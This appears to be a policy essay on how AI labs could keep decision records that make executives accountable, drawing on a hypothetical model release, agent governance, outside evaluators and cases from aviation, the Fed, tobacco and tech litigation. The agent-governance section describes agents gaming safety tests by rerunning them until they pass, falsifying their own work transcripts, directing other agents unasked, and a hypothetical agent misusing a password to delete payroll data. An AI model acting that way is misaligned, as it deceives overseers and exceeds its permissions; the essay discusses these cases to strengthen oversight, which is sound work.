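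| Can Ostrel undo it? | Ostrel can switch the agent off for everyone within an hour, which staff tested on 2 March. It cannot restore data that a customer has not backed up. |
| What reopens it | A confirmed case of password misuse at a customer; a monitor failure in more than 2% of the long runs; any increase in the 8-hour limit. Osei watches for all three. |
| Not covered | Medical or safety systems, use inside Ostrel, later versions of the model. |
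| Access and retention | Board and outside evaluators see everything. Staff see the limits and conditions. Keep for ten years after withdrawal. |
| Added on 20 April | Duarte finished the 200 runs. The agent used the password in 24, and the monitor missed 11. Marsh reopened the decision and kept the 8-hour limit (record 2027-088). |

The public summary could be three sentences long: "Helen Marsh approved the release of Ostrel 4 on 12 March 2027. One person objected, and Marsh overrode the objection. Ostrel is withholding the test results until March 2029 because they describe a weakness that attackers could use against customers."

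Marsh's decision is open to criticism. Nobody had tested the agent for eight hours, so her limit was a guess between two and 24 hours. The record is good because a reader can see from it that she was guessing.

### How an investigator would use it

In March 2028, Ostrel 4 runs for three days at a payroll company, uses an administrator's password and deletes the pay records of 40,000 people. A state investigator obtains record 2027-061 and everything that refers to it.

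The investigator can quickly establish that Marsh approved the release, that she had the authority to, and that she knew about the danger of long runs, because Duarte had described it to her two days earlier and Marsh had replied. By April, the larger test had confirmed the danger.

The record also helps Marsh. She had imposed an 8-hour limit, so a three-day run should have been impossible. Ostrel's software history shows that an engineer raised the limit to 72 hours on 9 September 2027. Any increase was supposed to reopen the decision, but the numbered list contains no new record for this one. The investigator asks the engineer where the request came from, and learns that the head of sales had promised the change to a customer.

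Osei should have noticed the change, but he had left in July. His successor had never signed for his open records, so the duty to watch the limit had passed to Osei's manager. The investigator now has a specific question to ask each of them, Osei's manager, Marsh and the head of sales, but this doesn't establish whether any of them broke the law.

Now suppose that Ostrel had kept this record instead:

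> Ostrel 4 release review, 15 March 2027. The Release Committee considered the evaluation results and stakeholder feedback. Residual risks are acceptable with appropriate mitigations in place. Approved. Evidence: see evaluation dashboard.

Every sentence in the record could be true, but the record doesn't show which of the committee's nine members attended. It mentions "stakeholder feedback" but not Duarte's objection, so the investigator has no reason to interview her. Staff update the dashboard every week, so it shows results for the current version of the model, not the ones the committee saw. The record says "appropriate mitigations" without specifying the eight-hour limit, so raising the limit in September contradicted nothing in writing. It is dated the day of the release, so the investigator can't tell whether the record predates the release.

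A person has to read each record, because software that checks whether staff have filled in the form would probably miss many defects. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with a single defect. The standard check for his template rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were all blank.

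### Standing instructions to AI agents

Labs increasingly give work to AI agents that run for weeks without anybody approving each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. The agent stores the instruction but not its purpose.

For example, an engineer tells an agent to rerun failed tests overnight, meaning tests that crashed before finishing. The agent also reruns safety tests that the model completed and failed, until the model happens to pass, so the lab's safety results look better than they should. The engineer joins another team in May, and by August nobody remembers the agent.

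Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, who writes down its purpose in one line. The agent should get only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it should stop on a set expiry date if nobody has renewed it. For the engineer's agent, the purpose might be "Restart tests that crashed before finishing". Anyone who compared that line with the agent's activity would see that the agent was doing something else. Even if nobody checked, the agent would stop on its expiry date unless someone renewed it.

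In a 2026 survey, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. The survey was conducted for a company that sells tools to control agents, and the paper that cites it warns readers to treat the figures as rough.

Some agents also make decisions that would need a record if a person made them. If an agent sorts security alerts and closes most of them as minor, nobody could write an entry for each one. The agent's owner should instead record the rule the agent follows and have a person check a sample of the alerts it closed. The owner then answers for every alert the agent closed as if they had closed it themselves.

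Agents can also direct one another, which a simple list of owners would not show. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside analysis of the Hugging Face incident, describes one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. No human had asked that agent to coordinate others. When an agent starts or directs others, they should inherit its owner, limits and expiry date, and a lab should treat instructions from any unregistered source as an alarm.

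Agents must not write their own logs, for the same reason that traders may not settle their own trades. In the July incident, agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts of their work to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. That is enough to undermine an investigation, because a reader doesn't know in advance which transcripts have been falsified.

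A separate monitoring system should therefore write the log and store it where the agent cannot reach it. The log should record what the computer did, because a copy of the agent's own report would repeat any falsehood in it. There may also be too much material for people to analyze without AI. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". A lab executive who relies on an AI summary of an agent's log should note this in the decision record as a further limit of the evidence.

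### What evaluators inside labs could check

No lab has a supervisor, but several have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and these evaluators could be the first independent readers of decision records. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It explained that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR had already spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

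OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. Under one agreement, six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. None of these questions covers who approved which decisions.

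Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a lab's safety claims. Evaluators could test claims about decisions in the same way, such as "Nobody restarts an evaluation after an alarm without a named person's approval."

An evaluator testing the decision records should start from a list the decision owners do not control, such as the log of every restarted run, and look for the record that belongs to each entry. Brandes cites research showing that a record written only by the company under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. The evaluator can then compare the test results in a few records with the raw data, and ask objectors privately whether the recorded objection is in their own words and whether they raised it before the decision.

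Evaluators can also compare what a lab publishes with its private version. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted that a factor above two was plausible. Readers of a decision summary would face the same problem, and only someone with the full record could warn them.

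Evaluators' contracts limit what they can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can demand redactions in set categories. These include confidential communications with lawyers, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). A lab might therefore keep the contents of its decision records out of an evaluator's report by classing them as legal advice. METR can still describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

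Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such evaluators can inspect and publish but cannot stop anything. Evaluators also have no general power to make an executive explain a decision. The essay *send them in* argues for placing outsiders permanently at each lab to read the logs, sit in on the company's internal chat and request conversations with executives. If they also had the decision records, they could ask Helen Marsh in April 2027, eleven months before anyone lost their pay records, why she had chosen eight hours.

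## Does personal exposure make people less candid and decisions worse?

Putting people's names to what they said can make them less candid even when nobody threatens to punish them. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Afterward they argued less but came better prepared, and their decisions may have improved.

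People who object to naming executives may worry that staff will stop reporting problems, that committee members will keep their doubts to themselves, that executives will refuse or put off decisions that would do good, or that able people will turn down safety jobs. A rule can cause one of these effects without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest. For example, a law that protects engineers who report mistakes will not persuade anyone to become head of safety.

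### Reporting mistakes

Aviation regulators depend on pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses that nobody else noticed. In Denmark, controllers often kept quiet when two aircraft came too close, because the authorities could punish them for mistakes they admitted.

Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. A pilot, controller or mechanic who reports an incident within 72 hours is now immune from prosecution and discipline for it, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Failing to report is an offence, and so is breaching the confidentiality of a report. An employer can still retrain someone or take them off the job, but not as a punishment.

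In the first year of Denmark's new reporting system, air traffic controllers reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, meaning aircraft that came closer than the rules allow, up from 15 a year before. Supporters of such laws often say instead that reports rose from 15 a year to 980. Both of those figures appear in Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an industry and government group, but most of the 980 reports were about other kinds of event.

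So the comparable increase was about threefold. Denmark's own account, ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), supports this reading, because it describes many of the air traffic reports as covering a type of event that people had not reported before. It also puts the rise in flight operations reports at more than 75%, which is large but far smaller than the difference between 15 and 980.

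Immunity may not explain even the threefold rise. The same law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and the Danish air traffic service set up a new investigation department, briefed its controllers and promised them feedback on every report.

An earlier change in Denmark is more revealing. In 1997, the freedom of information law required the aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, shows that by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 number. Parliament had introduced no new penalty, but a published report could also help a prosecutor, so it is unclear whether people feared embarrassment or punishment.

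Prosecution also seems to have discouraged reporting in the Netherlands. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off from Amsterdam in poor visibility after the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed the case for a 50% drop in reporting, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions, so its figure deserves some caution.

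Immunity removes only one reason people stay silent. Hudson adds in *Drawing the Line* that they may also fear looking unprofessional, or know that their superiors do not want to hear bad news. Making executives liable for problems they know about could make the last problem worse, because it would give them a reason to discourage reports.

One response is to protect the people who report and expose the people who decide. The Danish experience gives some support for protecting people who report, but it provides little evidence about exposing decision-makers, because the law did not make managers any more liable. A lab that tried both should send reports to someone other than the executive who would have to act on them, and keep a copy that the executive cannot delete.

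Some employees both report safety problems and help decide what to do about them. The on-call staff at OpenAI who traced a security alert to a test on 27 June 2026 also advised that the test could continue. A guide from the Global Aviation Information Network recommends a "substitution test" for such cases, which means considering whether an equally competent and well-motivated person could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. The psychologist James Reason, whose work the guide draws on, wrote in its foreword that aviation organisations judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If the share is similar at labs, protecting people who make honest mistakes would let few people escape a deserved penalty.

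### Arguing in meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish these transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

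Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they knew outsiders would read them. Greenspan had predicted that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether Federal Reserve policymakers voiced less disagreement after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of their meetings. They used records of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 that showed whether each member had spoken against the chairman's proposal. Formal votes hide most disagreement. Meade (2005) found that members dissented in 7.5% of votes but voiced disagreement about interest rates around 30% of the time. Members voiced less disagreement after 1993, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that they had less to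 disagree about in the later years.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members said over the same period. They separated each meeting into two parts. Members first presented prepared views on the economy, then Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The table covers the second part.

| In the policy debate | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
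|---|---|---|
| Statements made | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |
| Words spoken | +29.9% | No clear difference |

Members made fewer, longer speeches, with more data and less back-and-forth. But these averages could reflect other changes. The economy was different after 1993, and the Fed began lightly editing transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions.

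Hansen and colleagues therefore put more weight on the last column. It compares newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to build and so should react more strongly. Anything that affected everyone at the meeting cancels out. Newcomers withdrew from the policy debate more than veterans did and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of subjects. When the researchers tested the change as if it had happened in 1990, they found no similar pattern.

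They also measured influence, using a method like the one Google developed to rank web pages. After 1993, committee members, including Greenspan, were more likely to pick up subjects that newcomers had raised. The researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But more influential remarks are not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that this result alone does not show that US interest-rate policy improved.

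Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, try to measure accuracy with a mathematical model of how members behaved between 1970 and 2008. They estimate that publication reduced dissent on average but made members more likely to recommend the right policy. Recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms. Governors agreed for the sake of their reputations more often, and regional presidents less often. They had to infer the right policy from the model, so the results depend heavily on its assumptions.

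Members may also have moved their arguments out of the taped meetings. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, assume that members want to look competent and that open disagreement makes them look less so. If outsiders will read the transcript, members have a reason to settle their differences privately beforehand and then present a united front. Calomiris (2020) likewise holds that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. He notes that regional presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, while the governors, who worked in the same buildings as the chairman, had almost stopped dissenting.

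Private deals probably do not explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors, who could most easily meet Greenspan in private. Publication did not silence members permanently. According to Lacker (2024), regional presidents dissented frequently again during and after the 2007–09 recession, although the Fed was still publishing its transcripts.

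None of these people risked a fine or a lawsuit over what they said. The research therefore shows the effect of knowing that outsiders will eventually read your words under your name. Liability could make that effect larger, but the Fed's experience cannot show by how much.

Newcomers to the Fed's committee became more cautious even though publication was delayed by five years, a measure some people suggest to protect debate. The Bank of England's approach is more promising. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on another, and the Bank publishes only the second day's transcript, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues recommend this approach because it should keep the careful preparation without making the debate sterile, but they did not test it.

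A lab could let its release committee talk without a transcript, then require each member to write down their position and any objection before the decision takes effect. The decision owner could also speak last. On the Federal Reserve's policy committee, Greenspan opened the policy debate with his own proposal, so new members always knew what they would be disagreeing with.

### Defensive decisions

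A defensive decision is one where an executive chooses an option that is worse for the organisation but safer for themselves. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration for *C.Y.A.* (2019). On average, the managers described about a quarter of their most important recent decisions as defensive. This figure is rough because people may not remember or admit their motives accurately.

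Better evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors may order unnecessary tests in case a patient sues. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart patients in US states that had made malpractice claims harder to win or less valuable. Spending on their care fell by 5–9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, examined US military hospitals, where service members cannot sue over their treatment but their families can. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers measured.

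These doctors wasted money without making patients sicker. A lab executive who feared blame might similarly order another month of tests. Those tests could be more useful than an unnecessary scan, because nobody yet knows how much the standard tests miss. Labs also have strong commercial reasons to release models quickly, so some extra caution might only offset that pressure.

Exposure does more harm when acting requires a signature and doing nothing does not. Suppose a lab's monitoring system misses 20% of dangerous actions by its agents, and engineers have built a replacement that misses 10%. Whoever approves the replacement will be held responsible for its failures, while nobody has to sign for keeping the old one. A nervous executive might ask for more tests and leave the worse system running.

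The remedy is to treat waiting as a decision, with its own owner and reasons. The nearest evidence comes from deadlines for approving drugs. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees in return for meeting targets for how fast it reviewed their drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If they are right, pressure against delay changes decisions but can also rush them. A rule that accepts a well-explained decision to wait should create less pressure to hurry, though nobody seems to have tested such a rule directly.

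A separate remedy is to judge executives on how they decided rather than on the outcome. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed laboratory research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people think more carefully when they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about their reasoning and whose views they don't know. They tend to agree with the audience if they know its views, and to defend what they have already done if they learn about the audience only after committing themselves.

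This is good support for writing a decision record before the decision takes effect and having a neutral person review it. It may also help explain the behavior of the Fed's newcomers, who knew exactly what Greenspan thought.

A promise to judge a decision without regard to its outcome is hard to keep. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge medical decisions and told them how each had turned out. Participants rated the same decision less favourably when the patient had died, even though the doctor could not have known this would happen. An executive has reason to expect the same from investigators after a disaster. A lab could train its reviewers by having them grade a sample of old records before they learn the outcomes, but a court will always know the outcome.

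### Two security chiefs

A company's chief information security officer, like the head of safety at a frontier lab, warns about technical disasters that may never happen and usually depends on colleagues who control the budget and the launch dates. Two American cases alarmed security officers.

In November 2016, hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken the company's data, which included records on about 57 million customers and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency only ten days before. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A year later, under a new chief executive, Uber disclosed the breach and fired Sullivan.

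In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, Travis Kalanick, had known about the payment, but prosecutors did not charge him.

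The jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for hiding the breach, not for letting hackers in or misjudging a risk, so the case gives other security chiefs a reason to be more candid with regulators. They still had some reason for alarm, because other people at Uber knew about the payment to the hackers and only Sullivan stood trial.

SolarWinds, a software company, is the more worrying case for candour inside a firm. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers installed before anyone discovered the attack in December 2020. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud, alleging that they had misled investors about its security, partly through a statement on its website. As evidence, the SEC quoted internal presentations and messages, including Brown's own warning that the company's critical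 assets were in "a very vulnerable state".

Security chiefs told the court in a joint brief that using such warnings as evidence would discourage people from writing them. The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the fraud claim over the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had deceived anyone.

The warning hurt Brown only because the public statement described security more favorably. An officer who warns colleagues about a weakness and then refuses to approve a statement that understates it has much less to fear from this kind of claim. But a security chief who reads only the headlines might conclude that it is safer not to write the warning, even though Brown eventually escaped a penalty after two years as a defendant.

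A regulator could lower that risk by promising not to use an internal warning against the person who wrote it, unless they helped hide the problem. The Danish law gives similar protection to pilots and controllers. Its success suggests the idea is worth trying for safety staff, but pilots and controllers do not normally write to investors.

### Who takes the job

The security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 security chiefs for its 2024 *Voice of the CISO* report. It found that 66% were concerned about personal liability, and 72% would not join a company that did not insure them against it. BlackFog, another security company, surveyed 400 technology managers in the United States and Britain the same year. Seventy per cent said stories of security chiefs facing legal action had worsened their opinion of the role. But 41% said the trend had made boards take security more seriously, and 10%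 had received more money as a result.

Both companies sell security products and benefit from publicity about the dangers of the job. Their surveys measured attitudes and did not track whether respondents resigned, refused a job or wrote fewer warnings. There is no good evidence yet on what Sullivan's and Brown's peers did.

James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang compared company boards before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased directors' workload and legal risk. In *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (2009), they found that insurance premiums had doubled and that directors' pay had risen, especially at smaller companies. Companies could still fill their boards, but new directors were more likely to be lawyers, consultants, financial experts or retired executives, and less likely to be running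 a company themselves.

Doctors also respond to liability, but modestly. In *Impact of Malpractice Reforms on the Supply of Physician Services* (2005), Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker found that three years after states directly limited malpractice payouts, they had about 3.3% more doctors than they would otherwise have had.

On this evidence, a lab that exposed its head of safety to personal liability could probably still fill the post by paying more. A change in who applies might matter more than a drop in the number of applicants. If the post went to cautious lawyers instead of researchers who understood the models, the lab would make worse decisions, even though it would have someone to blame for them.

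The Proofpoint survey suggests that insurance should make recruitment easier, but insurance that covers everything removes much of the reason to be careful. A lab could instead insure its head of safety against legal costs and honest mistakes, and put in writing that the head of safety can stop a release. A careful candidate might also ask to see some of the lab's past decision records to check whether it listened to the previous head of safety.

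## Will labs respond by keeping fewer records?

Some labs would probably keep fewer records, at least of decisions they expect to look bad later. A record can show that an executive acted carefully or that she ignored a warning. Companies can avoid leaving damaging evidence by not writing things down, routing documents through lawyers to keep them confidential, or deleting them. Judges have criticised tobacco companies, Google and Meta over such practices. But researchers found little sign of a similar effect among British civil servants.

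### The incentive

A small model shows how the incentive works. A lab is deciding whether to keep a record of a safety decision, and:

- **B** is the record's everyday value to the lab
- **p** is the chance of an investigation
- **g** is the chance that the record would show reasonable care
- **D** is the legal exposure the record removes if it does
- **E** is the exposure it adds if it does not
- **S** is the penalty for having no record.

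The lab gains by keeping the record if B + p[gD − (1 − g)E + S] is above zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 1, p is 0.2, D is 20, E is 50, and there is no penalty for a missing record.

| Chance the record shows reasonable care | Net value of keeping it | Does the lab keep it? | Penalty needed to change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +3.6 | Yes | None |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | No | More than 3 |
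| 0.3 | −4.8 | No | More than 24 |

In the middle row, the record would on average remove 12 from the lab's exposure in an investigation but add 20, a net loss of 8. With a one in five chance of an investigation, the expected loss is 1.6, which is more than the record's everyday value of 1. The lab breaks even when g is about 0.64. Below that, it does better without a record, so the worst decisions are the most likely to go unrecorded.

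Harsher liability makes this worse. If E doubles to 100, the break-even point rises to about 0.79, and the lab stops recording some decisions that would probably have looked reasonable. More frequent investigations can also discourage record-keeping. When g is 0.6, the lab would keep the record if the chance of an investigation were one in ten, but not if it were one in five. Unless the penalty for a missing record is above 8, more frequent investigations weaken this lab's incentive to keep the record.

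The model treats the lab as a single decision-maker that calculates carefully, but real companies don't work that way. General Motors employees stopped taking notes because of a supposed instruction that nobody could later find. The executive who decides whether to write a note may also have the most to lose from it, while the lab gets most of the note's everyday value. Also, g is not fixed, because an executive who knows she must write down her reasons may make a better decision.

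### Tobacco

In 1985, Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, proposed removing research documents from the company's files as "deadwood" and advised that nobody make notes, memos or lists about the removal. His memo describing this advice survived. At Philip Morris, a research director named Thomas Osdene wrote himself a plan to ship documents to a laboratory in Cologne and have important letters sent to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

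Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) that the main US cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. She also found that they had destroyed documents to keep them out of lawsuits and had misused legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers from courts and investigators.

The tobacco companies still left an enormous archive, and a 1998 settlement with Minnesota made millions of pages public. They had kept their research because they needed it to design and sell cigarettes. Frontier labs have a similar reason to keep test results, since engineers need them to build the next model. A note explaining why an executive overrode those results is much less useful in daily work and easier to leave unwritten.

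Philip Morris also kept deleting emails more than 60 days old for at least two years after Kessler had ordered it to preserve them. In 2004, she fined the company and its parent $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of 11 employees who had broken the preservation rules, and barred the company from calling those employees as witnesses. The fine was trivial for a business with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

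### Google's chats

From 2008, Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless employees turned history on, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Google continued the practice after it received notice to preserve evidence for a government antitrust case. It also trained staff to add a lawyer to emails about sensitive matters and to avoid words such as "market share" and "dominance". Its outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then had to produce them after a review found they were not privileged.

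Senior people did this too. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai admitting that he had marked emails as privileged to show they were confidential, not to get legal advice.

Three judges considered the missing chats. In a case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato let the jury assume that the chats would have hurt Google (an "adverse inference"). The jury found against Google, and an appeals court upheld the verdict (McKeown 2025, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*). Nobody can tell how much the missing chats influenced the jurors, who had plenty of other evidence.

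Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the government's case over Google's search engine in August 2024, wrote that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". But he imposed no sanction, because the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable. He warned that companies that leave employees to decide what to preserve do so at their own peril, as Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) reported. In April 2025, in a case about online advertising, Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed no sanction for the same reason, although she wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable" (Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes the ruling). In the model, S was therefore zero in two of the three cases.

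The two judges' approach makes sense in a case against a company, but it is less helpful for identifying a responsible executive. Mehta could judge Google largely by its contracts and market position, without knowing who had argued for a particular clause in a chat. A court that has already found the company liable has little reason to look for such messages, but an investigator trying to learn who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July might need them.

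### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

In October 2025, Judge Williams ordered Meta to hand over four documents that it claimed were privileged (*District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). They contained messages from late 2022 and 2023 in which Meta's researchers discussed advice from its lawyers. By her account, the lawyers had advised removing findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. She said the lawyers had also tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and had suggested changes to a presentation meant for executives.

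Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or, in her court, similar misconduct. She found probable cause to apply the exception but did not find that Meta had done wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The District's appeals court refused to intervene in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, said the court refused because it found no "clear and indisputable error". The court could reach that conclusion without agreeing with Williams.

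Two California courts considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The federal court refused largely because earlier versions of the research documents still existed. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the judge ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. They included versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). If the earlier versions did not exist, the ruling would lose its main basis.

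Automatic version history let outsiders trace the edits without reading the lawyers' advice. It would not have helped if the lawyers had talked Meta out of doing a study, because there would have been no drafts to compare. A lab that feared the result of a test could similarly decide not to run it.

In August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a narrower view of privilege while presiding over a trial of four states' claims against Meta. She said that lawyers' comments on ongoing research are business advice and "not protected", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She would still rule on each message separately. She added that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, a witness could describe what the report had contained before the change.

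Business groups defend much of this advice as ordinary. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice say that lawyers review drafts to catch imprecise wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. They say lawyers also warn employees not to write things like "this is negligence" or create documents that don't reflect the company's final position.

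This advice makes some sense, because an engineer who writes "negligence" may only mean "mistake". But a tester's objection to a release is not the company's final position, so a lab that followed the advice strictly would lose such objections, the part of a decision record that investigators most need.

### OpenAI's deleted datasets

OpenAI has relied on legal privilege to withhold its reasons for a decision, though in a copyright case rather than a safety one. In 2018, an employee downloaded pirated books, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The company deleted the two datasets containing the books in mid-2022. Its lawyers first told authors who were suing that it deleted the datasets because nobody was using them. OpenAI later withdrew that explanation and said it would not offer any non-privileged reason.

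An OpenAI lawyer testified about who had been involved in deleting the datasets and when they had decided to do it, so the authors suing OpenAI learned the names but not the reasons. A junior judge ruled that OpenAI had lost its privilege, but Judge Stein (2026) overturned that ruling in February in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. OpenAI eventually recovered and handed over versions of the datasets, which the authors say are incomplete.

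OpenAI kept its reasons private, so it cannot argue that it believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful. That argument would require it to reveal the legal advice behind the belief. A successful good-faith defence can reduce damages to $200 per infringement, while damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

An executive accused of approving a dangerous model might not be able to waive privilege over a memo that would clear her. The privilege belongs to the company, which could refuse to release the memo.

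### British civil servants

The UK's Freedom of Information Act has let anyone request documents from public bodies since 2005. Ministers and senior officials complained that the Act would discourage people from writing things down. *Fear of information stalks corridors of Whitehall*, a newspaper column Hazell wrote before the Act took effect, mentioned reports that the Cabinet Office was destroying all emails more than three months old.

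Robert Hazell and his colleagues at University College London's Constitution Unit then looked for lasting effects: less thorough advice, less frank discussion among ministers and poorer official records. They interviewed 100 people for a study of central government and 20 for a separate project, according to *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015), the minutes of a meeting with the head of a commission reviewing the Act. Ministers strongly believed that the Act was having these effects, but Hazell had found no strong evidence that it directly caused them.

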